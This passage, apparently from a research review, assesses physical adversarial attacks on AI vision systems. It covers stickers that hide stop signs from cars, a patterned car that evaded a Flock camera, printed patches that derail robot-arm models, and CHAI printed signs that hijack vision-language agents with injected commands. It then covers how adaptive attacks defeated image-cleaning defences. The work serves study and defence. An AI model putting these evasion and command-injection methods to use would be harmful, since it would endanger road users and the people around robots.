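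$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-g_i)^{\,m/n}.$$

An attack that always works in the nearer half of the approach and never in the farther half has an average success rate of 50%. If the attack hides a sign, its SysHA is 0%, because the car detects the sign in the farther half and remembers it. If the attack makes a false sign appear, its SysAA is 100%.

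A hiding attack has to work at every look, while an appearing attack has to work only once. So if both have the same success rates in every range and there is at least one full look, hiding can't be easier than appearing. With five looks and a 50% chance at each, for example, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing 97%.

The formula also suggests that the low speed was a weakness of the test on the roof. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign that it can detect from 30 m, it gets about 13 attempts at 5 mph but only about two at 35 mph. A pattern that defeats 90% of attempts would hide the sign throughout 24% of slow approaches and 82% of fast ones. The car park's speed limit required slow driving, which gave the sign readers more chances than they would have in traffic. The overall rate of 6.67% may therefore understate the danger at normal speeds. The low speed also makes the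 two successes more impressive, since car 2 memorises a sign within a second and the stickers still hid the stop sign throughout every slow approach.

### Published attacks measured again

The researchers reprinted the three attacks, filmed them outdoors and calculated SysHA for the detectors for which the original papers reported white-box results. The table gives the hiding rate in each distance range.

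| Distance to sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

FTE hides the sign in most frames within 10 m but almost never works at 15 to 20 m, so the car has probably already detected the sign by the time the attack takes effect. RP2's near-perfect success rates beyond 20 m may have little to do with the stickers, because its target, YOLOv2, failed to detect even an unaltered stop sign at that distance in the earlier closed-loop study.

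The SysHA values are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of 0.05 to 1 second. For the shortest time, the formula treats frames 0.05 seconds apart as independent, which makes hiding look much harder than it is. With RP2's rates, the formula gives practically zero for the shortest time but about 20% for one second at 35 mph. The 6.6% therefore depends heavily on the memorising time, which nobody has measured precisely. The cars needed at most a second but may have needed far less.

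**Role of memorisation.** On six networks that the attackers had not used, the three attacks hid the sign in an average of 39.1% of frames, but their mean SysHA was only 12.6%. Wang and colleagues note that this resembles the low success rate on the commercial cars, and suggest that memorisation may be a major reason for it. However, the comparison mixes speeds, and the formula would predict far fewer successes at 5 mph than at 25 to 35 mph. The results for individual cars don't fit the explanation well either. Car 1 doesn't memorise signs but still resisted every attack, while the only car that any attack fooled does memorise them. Memorisation must make it harder to hide a sign from a car that uses it, but the cars' sign-recognition systems probably also differ in ways that external tests can't reveal.

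Measuring success at system level changes which attacks look dangerous. With full access to the detector, Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack had a frame-by-frame success rate about three times that of their appearing attack. At system level, the appearing attack was more successful, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. On unfamiliar networks, the rates were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding. Nesting one false sign inside another, so that the pattern works both near and far, raised the average frame-by-frame success rate of an appearing attack from below 70% to above 80%, but raised the system-level rate only from 98.2% to 100%.

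These appearing rates come from academic detectors combined with a model of the cars' memory. Wang and colleagues did not show any false signs to the four cars. A manufacturer may also require more evidence than the model assumes before its cars display a new sign, which would lower the rates.

A third case is an attack that makes a car misread a sign, as in the work of Morgulis and colleagues. Its success depends on whether the car replaces an earlier reading with a later one. If the car keeps its first reading, the pattern has to work at long range, but if each new reading replaces the last, the pattern has to work only when the car is close to the sign. Wang and colleagues do not establish which rule commercial cars follow.

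### The patterned car at DEF CON

In August 2026 a privacy project called noRecognition reported success against a roadside camera made by Flock Safety. Flock's cameras read number plates and record a car's make, colour and other features. Bill Swearingen, the cybersecurity professional behind the project, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computed pattern, and his team drove it past one camera during the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying afterwards, "We proved it was effective." According to the Italian site Assodigitale, the project says the car triggered no alert, although the system kept the video.

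This is a report of one car and one camera. Centrum.cz's Czech article *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* noted later in August that the project had published no independent audit, raw logs or complete video. A count of passes with and without the wrap would matter because the cameras also make mistakes without it. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* cites a report by the town of Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Reading a plate is a different task from detecting a car, but the error rate illustrates why one missed car is weak evidence that the wrap works.

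The project's larger numbers come from computer tests. Swearingen told reporters that he had run about 31 million tests and had beaten all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock's plate readers. According to Assodigitale, these tests simulated the printing and the camera, the project had full access to the networks' weights, and no single pattern had beaten all 11 detectors. The best result against a detector extracted from a real camera was 148 missed detections in 240 cases (61.7%). If that rate applied to each of five independent frames, a car would escape detection in all five about 9% of the time.

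Fast Company Middle East reports that Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their networks on them. This also prevents other researchers from checking them. The project also sells patterned clothing, and its crowdfunding campaign raised over $40,000 against a goal of $5,000, according to Centrum.cz. There is less evidence for the clothing than for the car. Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) reported in June that the project tested garments by swapping patterns into photographs of people in plain clothes, and that testing printed fabric with physical cameras was still a goal.

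Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* describes a video of a test with the Yaris, which the car channel Donut Media released in September. The video probably shows the August test, since Donut Media took part in it and had promised footage. When the car was unwrapped, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car when the bodywork was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

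The video therefore supports a much narrower claim than the first reports made. Carscoops mentions no run with a plain wrap over the bodywork and windows, so covering the glass may have mattered more than the pattern. Swearingen says that the camera saves a photograph only if it is at least 75% confident. If he is right, a drop in confidence of less than about 20 points was enough, whereas the project's computer tests counted a success only when confidence fell below 25%. A camera with a lower threshold might have detected the same car.

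### Deliberate misuse

The people who ran these tests all meant to publish the results. The tests show that a pattern can fool some products, but they can't show how often anyone uses one to cause harm.

Accident records would probably undercount physical attacks on cars. A car that misses an altered stop sign may leave the same data as one that misses a dirty or badly lit sign. Investigators would have to recover the sign and test it on the same software to tell the two apart. Successful attempts to evade a camera are even harder to count because they produce no alert.

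## Experiments on robots and models that read text

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments only identify what is in an image, and other software determines the response, whereas a network that controls a robot outputs the movements directly. In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020), Aishan Liu and colleagues attacked simulated agents that move through a house to answer questions about it. Because such an agent relies on its past views as well as the present one, the attack identified the views that most influenced the agent's decisions, then altered the texture and shape of objects in them. More recent experiments target vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some of these experiments use printed patches and real robot arms.

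### From image to movement

Many of these experiments attack OpenVLA, an open-source model. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write its calculation as

$$a=f_{act}\big(f_{llm}([\,f_{prj}(f_{v}(x)),\;\text{tok}(l)\,])\big).$$

The vision encoder f_v converts the image x into lists of numbers, and the projector f_prj puts them in the same format as the tokens (word fragments) of the instruction l. A language model, f_llm, processes the image and instruction together. The action head f_act converts the result into a movement a, typically seven numbers that set the gripper's change of position, its rotation and whether it opens or closes.

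The robot repeats this calculation many times during a task. If s is the physical state of the robot and the objects around it, f the whole model, W the laws of motion and R the camera, then

$$a_t=f(x_t,l),\qquad s_{t+1}=W(s_t,a_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=R(s_{t+1}).$$

A robot's wrong movement changes the next image the model receives, and so the next movement. In simulated tests in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a patch usually turned the arm's direction of movement by 30° to 60° in the first frame in which it appeared. With an error of 45°, a gripper that moves 5 cm ends up about 4 cm from where it should be.

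Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, describe how an error in perception can grow as it spreads to planning and action. But repeating these steps also lets a robot correct itself. Wang and colleagues found that short, tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt, because the arm could correct small deviations before the task ended.

### Printed patches and real arms

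Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker sees only the opening frames of a task and must then leave one fixed pattern in view. They placed the pattern where the model's attention was strongest. Attention weights set how much each part of the image affects the processing of each word. The pattern shifts attention away from the objects named in the instruction and steers the arm towards a sharply curved path. The attacker needs some access to the model's internal signals.

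For the physical test, the researchers printed an 18 cm square patch and mounted it on a rigid support, roughly facing a camera above the workspace. With the patch in view, the success rate of a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so chance can't explain drops this large.

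However, the test had no ordinary printed sheet as a control, and any unfamiliar object in view may disturb these models. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Patch Removal* that, in simulated long tasks, a patch of random noise lowered the original OpenVLA's success rate from 54.2% to 24.2%, while an optimised patch lowered it to 0.8%. If a plain sheet had halved the real arm's success rate on the bottle task to 36%, the pattern itself would account for only 24 of the 60 percentage points lost.

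### Patches for unfamiliar models

Lu and colleagues used OpenVLA to make patches, then tested them on other models without using any information from those models. They made one set from simulated scenes and another from recordings of real robots. The table gives the target models' success rates in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of manipulation tasks. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster model derived from OpenVLA, and π0 has a different architecture and training data.

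| Target model | No patch | Patch built on simulated scenes | Patch built on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task group | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The patches transferred well to close relatives of OpenVLA but barely affected π0. Lu and colleagues explain transfer by a similarity between the models' internal representations. Let Δz be the change that a patch makes to the surrogate's representation and Δg the change it makes to the target's. If a linear map relates the two representations, then

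$$\|\Delta g\|\geq\sigma\|\Delta z\|-\varepsilon,$$

where σ is the least that the map can stretch any change and ε limits the part that the map doesn't explain. A large change in the surrogate therefore guarantees a change in the target, provided that σ isn't close to zero and ε is small. In their measurements, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's representation. Even a guaranteed change may be too small to make the robot fail.

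The paper labels its results for the real recordings "physical", but the researchers scored those patches in the simulator too. Its evidence from a real robot is qualitative. The researchers ran three tasks three times each with a printed patch, and the robot failed all nine trials. This result is compatible with a true failure rate as low as 72%, and the researchers give no failure rate without the patch.

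Lu and colleagues give two reasons why physical transfer is harder. Real scenes have more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion than simulated ones. A real robot's controller also smooths its path, which can partly compensate for wrong decisions. The second reason is plausible for real arms, but it can't explain the gap between the last two columns of the table, since neither involved a real arm.

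### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

The patches described so far look like coloured noise. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made more natural ones with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. They added some noise to an ordinary picture and let the generator remove it, adjusting each step towards a pattern that would make the robot perform a chosen action, such as standing still. When they had no access to the robot's model, they estimated these adjustments from the movements it returned for trial images. This took about 200,000 queries per patch at the default setting.

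In LIBERO, OpenVLA failed 86.0% of tasks under the query version, compared with 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with the ordinary picture, so optimisation accounts for about 46 percentage points. The robot performed the attacker's chosen action in 67.3% of steps, compared with 25.0% without a patch, which is better evidence than the failure rate that the attacker controlled its behaviour. Han and colleagues judged naturalness with six computed measures of image quality, which don't show whether a person in the room would find the picture suspicious.

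They also printed a patch and showed it to a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. They don't report the number of trials, so the test shows that the attack can work on a real arm but doesn't measure how reliably.

### Effects that outlast the patch

Wu and colleagues tested in simulation whether removing a patch solves the problem, as the bread test might suggest. They saved the state of the robot and its surroundings at chosen moments during an attack, then removed the patch and let the same model continue, with as many steps left as in an undisturbed run.

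Three controls tested whether any lasting harm came from the optimised pattern. One used a patch of random noise. The other two replaced the patch with errors added directly to the robot's movements, matched in size to those the adversarial patch had caused. These errors pointed in a new random direction each time in one control and in a constant direction in the other. The table gives the share of long tasks that OpenVLA-OFT still completed, with time measured from when the patch first had a sustained effect on the robot's movements.

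| Time under attack | Adversarial patch | Errors in a constant direction | Errors in random directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2.0 s | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

After two seconds, the difference between the adversarial patch and constant-direction errors was 50.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 37.7 to 62.3. The size and persistence of the errors alone therefore can't explain the harm. Wu and colleagues could not identify the cause. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps, so the robot might have recovered in some of those runs with more time.

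This is consistent with the bread test. An arm that stands still can continue once the patch is gone because its surroundings are unchanged, but an arm that moves wrongly may push an object or end up in an unfamiliar position. In the experiment, however, the patch was pasted at a fixed place in the images from two cameras, one of them on the moving wrist. A single printed sheet could not stay fixed in both views. No physical test has yet measured how long such effects last.

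### Choosing which object the robot mishandles

An attacker may want one part of a task to fail. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a patch to lie beneath an object the robot has to handle, so an attacker can change the target by moving the patch. They built it using one model and tested it on four others, two of which were vision-language-action models. Without a patch, all five models completed 93% to 99% of simulated tasks. They completed 26% to 50% with whichever of two patch designs was stronger on average. With a random patch in the same place, they completed 62% to 92%. The optimised patch had much less effect elsewhere on the table.

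The researchers then took six tasks with two movable objects and put the patch beneath the second. The robots completed only 7 of 300 attempts, but in 90% of the failed ones they had handled the first object correctly. This supports the claim that the patch's position determines the target. However, a robot that handles the objects in order would produce the same results if it simply failed late in the task. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by placing the patch beneath the first object and checking whether the robot still handles the second. Liu and colleagues also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot, but these rates all come from simulation.

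### Defences tested on robots

Simple image processing gave little protection. In simulation, Wang and colleagues' patch made the robot fail 81.0% of tasks without a defence, 79.2% after JPEG compression and 80.2% after blurring. Han and colleagues compressed images much more heavily, and OpenVLA still failed 90% of tasks. Reducing the number of colour levels or adding noise left failure rates at 98% or more. JPEG compression had stopped many of the faint changes in the early print experiments from working, but these patches cover a larger area with strong contrast and don't depend on fine detail.

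Retraining worked better if the new weights were switched on quickly. Wu and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights on images from attacks, so that the robot would move correctly with the patch still in view. They tested these weights on new patches of the same type, starting from states in which recovery was still possible. Switching them on 0.4 seconds after the attack took effect raised success on long tasks from 7.7% to 47.4%, but waiting two seconds raised it only to 20.5%. Ordinary training on images with adversarial patches did about as well, with 48.7% and 21.8%, so the benefit didn't depend on collecting states from attacks in progress. They did not test adaptive attacks.

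### Commands on printed signs

In *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), Luis Burbano and colleagues (2025) put readable commands in the camera's view instead of abstract patterns. They targeted agents built on large vision-language models, general-purpose networks that accept images and text and answer in text. The attack searches for wording that the model is likely to follow, then adjusts how and where the words appear in the scene.

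The attack's highest success rates were 95.5% against a drone's object tracker, 81.8% against a driving agent and 68.1% against a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing, all in simulated or recorded scenes. The researchers also put printed signs in front of a small robotic car and reported success rates above 87%. The car test shows that a real camera can pick up the command, but the setting was much simpler than a street, with only a small car and a few signs.

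A patch and a sign exploit different weaknesses. A patch distorts the network's internal representation of the scene, so that it no longer locates the cup correctly, for example. The network may read a sign correctly but mistake its words for an instruction from the user. This confusion is possible in models like OpenVLA because the image and the instruction enter the language model as one sequence, as the formula shows, and only training teaches the model which part to follow. A sign should therefore often still work after its wording or typeface is changed, whereas a patch would normally stop working if its pixels were rearranged.

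Image-cleaning defences would probably miss a clearly printed command, because it has the same texture as any other sign. Blurring the image until the model can't read the command would also remove useful text. A robot that never needs to read could cover all the text in its images, but a car has to read road signs, so its software needs a way to decide which text to follow.

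## Experiments on defences that clean or screen the image

Some pre-processing defences clean the image, while others only screen it and raise an alarm. Both kinds need a cue that distinguishes an adversarial pattern from the rest of the image. An attacker who knows the cue can try to design a pattern without it.

### Smoothing sharp detail

Patches optimised pixel by pixel tend to look like coloured noise, with large jumps between neighbouring pixels. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used these jumps as their cue. The gradient in their title belongs to the picture, not to the network's error. It measures how quickly the pixel values x change in the horizontal direction a and the vertical direction b:

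$$\|\nabla x\|=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}.$$

They rescale this measure so that it runs from 0 at the smoothest point of the image to 1 at the sharpest, and call the result g. They then divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and set g to zero in any block where its average is no more than 0.1. The cleaned image is

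$$D(x)=x\,(1-\lambda g),$$

where λ sets the strength and λg can't exceed 1.

Consider a chequered block in which every pixel differs by the same amount from its neighbours. If the sharpest point in the image is a full jump from black (0) to white (1) in both directions, g equals that difference. With λ = 2.3, the rule gives:

| Pixel values in the block | g | Multiplier | Values after cleaning |
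|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.32 and 0.22 |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.04 | 1 (below the threshold) | 0.52 and 0.48 |

The harshest pattern turns black, the second loses almost half its contrast and the faintest passes unchanged. Averaging over blocks protects ordinary outlines. An edge two pixels wide with g = 0.6 fills 30 of a block's 225 pixels, so the average is 0.08, below the threshold, and the block is unchanged. But any pattern that is smooth enough also stays below the threshold, and attackers who print their patterns already favour smooth ones.

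Naseer and colleagues digitally pasted patches near the borders of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing classifiers. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Defence | No patch | Patch on 2% of the image | Patch on 4% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| Gradient smoothing, λ = 1.5 | 72.7% | 67.7% | 55.7% |
| Gradient smoothing, λ = 2.3 | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
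| Digital watermarking | 52.8% | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 22.0% |

Smoothing restored most of the lost accuracy and reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 5 percentage points. Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, uses a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most affect the network's output. It looks for an unusually dense region in the map and removes that region from the image. With this defence, the classifier was more accurate on images with a patch than on clean ones. The densest region of a clean image's map is usually the object, so a false alarm removes the pixels needed for classification.

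### Attackers who know the defence

Naseer and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack. Their block threshold has no usable gradient, so the attack ran each trial image through the defence but computed the gradients as if the defence had left the image unchanged. It succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% with no defence. They concluded that smoothing resisted such attacks well.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, included the smoothing step in the gradient. If the block passes the threshold and λg is below 1, the cleaned value of pixel i depends on the original value of pixel j as follows:

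$$\frac{\partial D_i}{\partial x_j}=(1-\lambda g_i)\,\delta_{ij}-\lambda x_i\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_j},$$

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same pixel and 0 otherwise. The earlier attack kept only δᵢⱼ. The last term tells the attacker when a change would make the pattern sharper and so cause more of it to disappear. With that information, the optimisation can look for a pattern that fools the network and is also smooth enough to survive.

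Against watermarking, the cruder approximation was enough. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet photographs with digitally pasted patches.

| Defence | Patch size (pixels) | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing | 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Gradient smoothing | 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% |
| Gradient smoothing | 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |
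| Digital watermarking | 42 × 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 52 × 52 | 49% | 8% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 × 60 | 45% | 5% |

Chiang and colleagues allowed patches only in the corners of the image, so an attacker free to choose the position could do at least as well. Their result shows that a defence can pass its designers' own adaptive test and then fail a better one, though not that every cleaning defence must fail. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) points out that any attack that fools the rule for finding the patch can defeat the removal step. According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), such failures inspired many of the defences with a proof of robustness, including some that mask parts of the image.

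The defence in *All You Need is RAW* first uses a network to estimate the raw sensor readings behind an image. A second network and a conventional image processor each turn these readings back into a picture, and the defence blends the two pictures. It includes the conventional processor because an attacker can't differentiate it, but the attack on watermarking shows how to get round such an obstacle. The defence targets faint changes over the whole image, which printing and photographing often destroy anyway.

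### Finding the whole patch

A defender can train a network to recognise patches instead of writing a rule for what they look like. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a segmentation network to mark every pixel that belongs to a patch. They first trained it on 55,000 images containing patches made to fool an object detector. To make the network harder to evade, they then trained it further on patches optimised to fool it.

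The second step, shape completion, fills in what the network missed. Suppose that the patch is a square s pixels wide. Let M be the set of pixels that the network marked, Q any square of that size, and d(M, Q) the number of pixels that belong to one but not the other. The defence covers every square for which

$$\frac{d(M,Q)}{s^2}\leq\gamma .$$

If the true patch meets this condition, the defence is certain to cover all of it. Suppose the network marks only the left 80 columns of a 100 × 100-pixel patch. It has missed 2,000 of the 10,000 pixels, so the true square qualifies when γ = 0.2. Squares up to 20 pixels further left also qualify, because each column they gain on the left replaces an unmarked one on the right. The defence therefore covers an area 120 pixels wide to be sure of removing the patch. When the patch size is unknown, the defence tries several sizes, starting with a small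 γ and raising it until some square qualifies or γ reaches a limit.

The method is guaranteed to cover the patch only when the network's marks are close enough, and covering the patch doesn't guarantee that the detector will then give the right answer. Liu and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on 1,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 100-by-100-pixel patches pasted in digitally. The table gives the detector's mean average precision.

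| Defence | No patch | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| JPEG compression | 45.6% | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Gradient smoothing | 42.7% | 35.2% | 15.9% |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |

Smoothing again failed against an adaptive attack, whereas Segment and Complete lost only one more point. Precision on clean images didn't change, so the false alarms from Segment and Complete must have done little harm. Most of the protection came from training on patches that target the segmentation network. Without that training or shape completion, precision under adaptive attack was 18.7%. The training raised it to 40.5%, and adding completion raised it to 44.0%. Completion mattered more on aerial images, where it raised precision from 15.4% to 22.1%.

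Liu and colleagues used the strongest adaptive attack they had found, but a stronger one may exist, as it did for smoothing. They also weakened the cue by limiting how far a patch could change the pixels beneath it. The defence became less effective as the patch grew fainter, although it still helped. Circles, triangles and other shapes reduced its effectiveness less than faint patches did, even though it had been trained on squares.

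The defence adds a moderate amount of computation. The time for shape completion grows only linearly with the number of pixels, and the segmentation network is much smaller than the detector. Training the segmentation network against adaptive patches took about eight hours on ten graphics processors for COCO, while adversarial training of the detector took about 32 hours for each of ten passes through the data.

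### Entropy, context and repainting

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, used local entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a small window are. If pₖ is the share of pixels with value k, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k .$$

A window of one colour has an entropy of 0, a black-and-white chequerboard has 1, and a window with 16 equally common shades has 4. Entropy measures the variety of shades rather than sharpness, so a gentle ramp through 16 shades has a higher entropy than a chequerboard, even though the chequerboard has the largest possible jumps between shades.

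*SpaNN* (2025) describes how Jedi works. Jedi maps the entropy of the image and keeps the regions above a threshold, which it calculates partly from statistics on clean images. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, refines this map, and Jedi then repaints the marked area to match its surroundings. In the version that *SpaNN* describes, the classifier labels the image before and after repainting, and a change of label counts as a detected attack. A busy hedge with high entropy therefore doesn't cause an alarm unless repainting it changes the label.

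Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detected 90% of patches on average and recovered up to 94% of successful attacks, compared with 75% for gradient smoothing and 65% for *Jujutsu* (2021), an earlier defence that detects patches and then repairs the image. The 94% is a best case, and a recovery rate doesn't measure the effect on clean images. Jedi also detected realistic patches made with generator networks, which had defeated earlier defences. An attacker would have to use few shades or large plain areas to remove the cue Jedi relies on, which leaves less freedom to fool the network.

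PAD (Jing et al., 2024) looks for regions that have little to do with their surroundings and whose image quality differs from the rest of the picture, then blacks them out. A patch pasted into an image file often differs in quality because it hasn't gone through the same camera and compression as the rest. A printed patch is photographed along with the scene, so its quality should differ less. A patch that suits its surroundings, such as one that looks like a picture on a wall, should be harder to detect from context.

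DIFFender, a 2023 defence by Kang and colleagues, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. A model trained on ordinary pictures tends to restore an unnatural patch less consistently than the scene around it, and the differences show where the patch is. The model then repaints that area. An attacker could try to remove this cue by making the patch with a diffusion model too, as Han and colleagues did to fool robots. Running a large diffusion model on every frame would also take far more computation than applying a smoothing filter, which matters in a moving car.

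### Photographs of printed patches

Most of these results come from patches pasted into image files. Liu and colleagues also used APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in real surroundings. The patches were designed to make a detector report a particular object that isn't there. The researchers outlined every patch by hand, trained their segmentation network on photographs of 54 patches and tested the defence on 138 photographs of the other six.

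With Segment and Complete, the attack success rate fell from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3. This is encouraging, but the difference is only eight photographs, showing no more than six different patches. The rate was low even without the defence because the patches' designers had optimised them on other detectors. Nobody had designed the patches to evade Segment and Complete, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against a printed adaptive patch.

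Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) searched for patches by looking for areas with many edges, and tested the method on parts of APRICOT and COCO. On images with a patch, the area shared by the marked region and the true patch was over 88% of their combined area. For comparison, moving the outline of a square 100 pixels wide sideways by 6 pixels gives about 89%. This is accurate enough for most repairs, but testing on images with patches doesn't measure how often the method marks an ordinary poster or a patterned shirt.

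### High-resolution driving images

A defence can also fail because the images differ from those its designers used. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested PAD and NAPGuard, a network that draws a box around any patch it finds. The researchers digitally pasted patches onto pedestrians in INRIA, a widely used collection of pictures of people, and in four collections of driving images. For PAD, the table gives the share of images in which at least one person went undetected, with no reported box touching them. For NAPGuard, it gives the network's average precision in finding the patches.

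| Images | Average size (pixels) | Person missed, without PAD | Person missed, with PAD | NAPGuard's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 631 × 647 | 23.3% | 18.0% | 99.5% |
| KITTI | 1,234 × 373 | 38.4% | 50.7% | 58.2% |
| BDD100K | 1,280 × 720 | 60.0% | 57.3% | 50.9% |
| nuImages | 1,600 × 900 | 54.4% | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| A2D2 | 1,920 × 1,208 | 43.1% | 48.4% | 49.7% |

NAPGuard's precision fell by at least 40 percentage points on the driving images, where it often missed the patch or drew too small a box around it. Cao and colleagues write that PAD performed well on INRIA, but it reduced the share of images with a missed person by only 5 points there, compared with 6 on nuImages. On KITTI and A2D2, more people went undetected with PAD than without it. PAD often left most of the patch in place and sometimes blacked out buildings behind the pedestrians, and a misplaced black area can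 hide a person just as a patch can.

Cao and colleagues attribute both defences' good results on INRIA to their having been trained on it. This may be true of NAPGuard, but PAD's designers describe it as needing no additional training. Cao and colleagues also mention the small size of pedestrians in driving scenes, which could explain both failures. Resolution alone seems a weaker explanation, because an average KITTI image has only about 13% more pixels than an average INRIA image, yet NAPGuard's precision fell from 99.5% to 58.2%.

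The researchers also took video from a car slowly approaching a pedestrian who wore a printed patch, and a detector missed the person for 2.3 seconds. They don't report running PAD or NAPGuard on that video, so the evidence that these defences fail comes only from digital tests.

### Unseen patches and noise

Kumar and Agarwal (*The Unseen Adversaries*, 2026) measured how much a screen's ability to detect a patch depends on having been trained on that patch. They pasted ten published patches into photographs from ImageNet and COCO. An existing network converted each photograph into a list of features, and a simple classifier learned to separate patched images from clean ones. The screen flags images without repairing them.

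When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best combination was about 99% accurate. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such figures can give a false sense of security. They then trained the screen on one patch at a time and tested it on the other nine. The best combination in this test, which used a vision transformer to extract the features, averaged 79.9% accuracy on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Randomly changing the colour, shape or content of the training images hardly helped.

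They also added random noise digitally to imitate noisy camera images. On unseen patches, this lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 percentage points. The noise made the attacked networks less accurate too. ResNet-18 labelled 76.1% of clean images correctly, 29.8% with a patch and 3.4% with a patch and noise. The comparison has no images with noise alone, so it doesn't show how much of the drop from 29.8% to 3.4% came from the noise itself and how much from combining it with the patch.

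Accuracy also combines false alarms with missed patches, and the balance matters because patches are rare. If one image in 1,000 contains a patch, a screen that detects 99% of patches and wrongly flags 1% of clean images will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. If both error rates were 20%, it would raise about 250. A car that braked at every alarm would be dangerous, so the response would have to be milder or depend on further evidence. All ten patches also predate the screen, so they do not test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

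### Light and whole garments

These experiments all concern patches with clear borders. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, note that defences tend to work against particular attacks and that none covers every threat. The tests of *SLAP* support this for attacks that use light, since defences built for printed patches failed to stop a projected pattern.

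Some physical attacks may not produce the cues these defences rely on. A triangular shadow on a road sign is sharp only along its edges, so gradient smoothing would probably not remove it. The shadow may also lower local entropy instead of raising it. The soft blobs from a sticker on the lens are more like the faint patches that made Segment and Complete less effective. Stripes from a flickering lamp can cross the whole picture, and a defence that covered them all would leave little for the network to recognise.

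With clothing, the difficulty is removing the adversarial texture without removing the person. A defence might find the texture easily, because it may have plenty of sharp detail and high entropy. Covering a patterned board leaves the holder's head and legs visible, but covering a patterned shirt and trousers removes most of the person. Repainting could be worse, because the defence might fill the area with a plausible background and so help the attacker hide the person. A screening defence avoids this problem, since an alarm about the garment also indicates that somebody may be wearing it.

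## Experiments on defences built into the network

In-processing defences are meant to make the network produce the correct output while the adversarial pattern is still in view. Most of the evidence concerns adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the network during training and trains it to produce the correct outputs for the attacked images. The defender has to choose which attacks to train on, so the value of the defence depends largely on whether it also protects against patterns left out of training.

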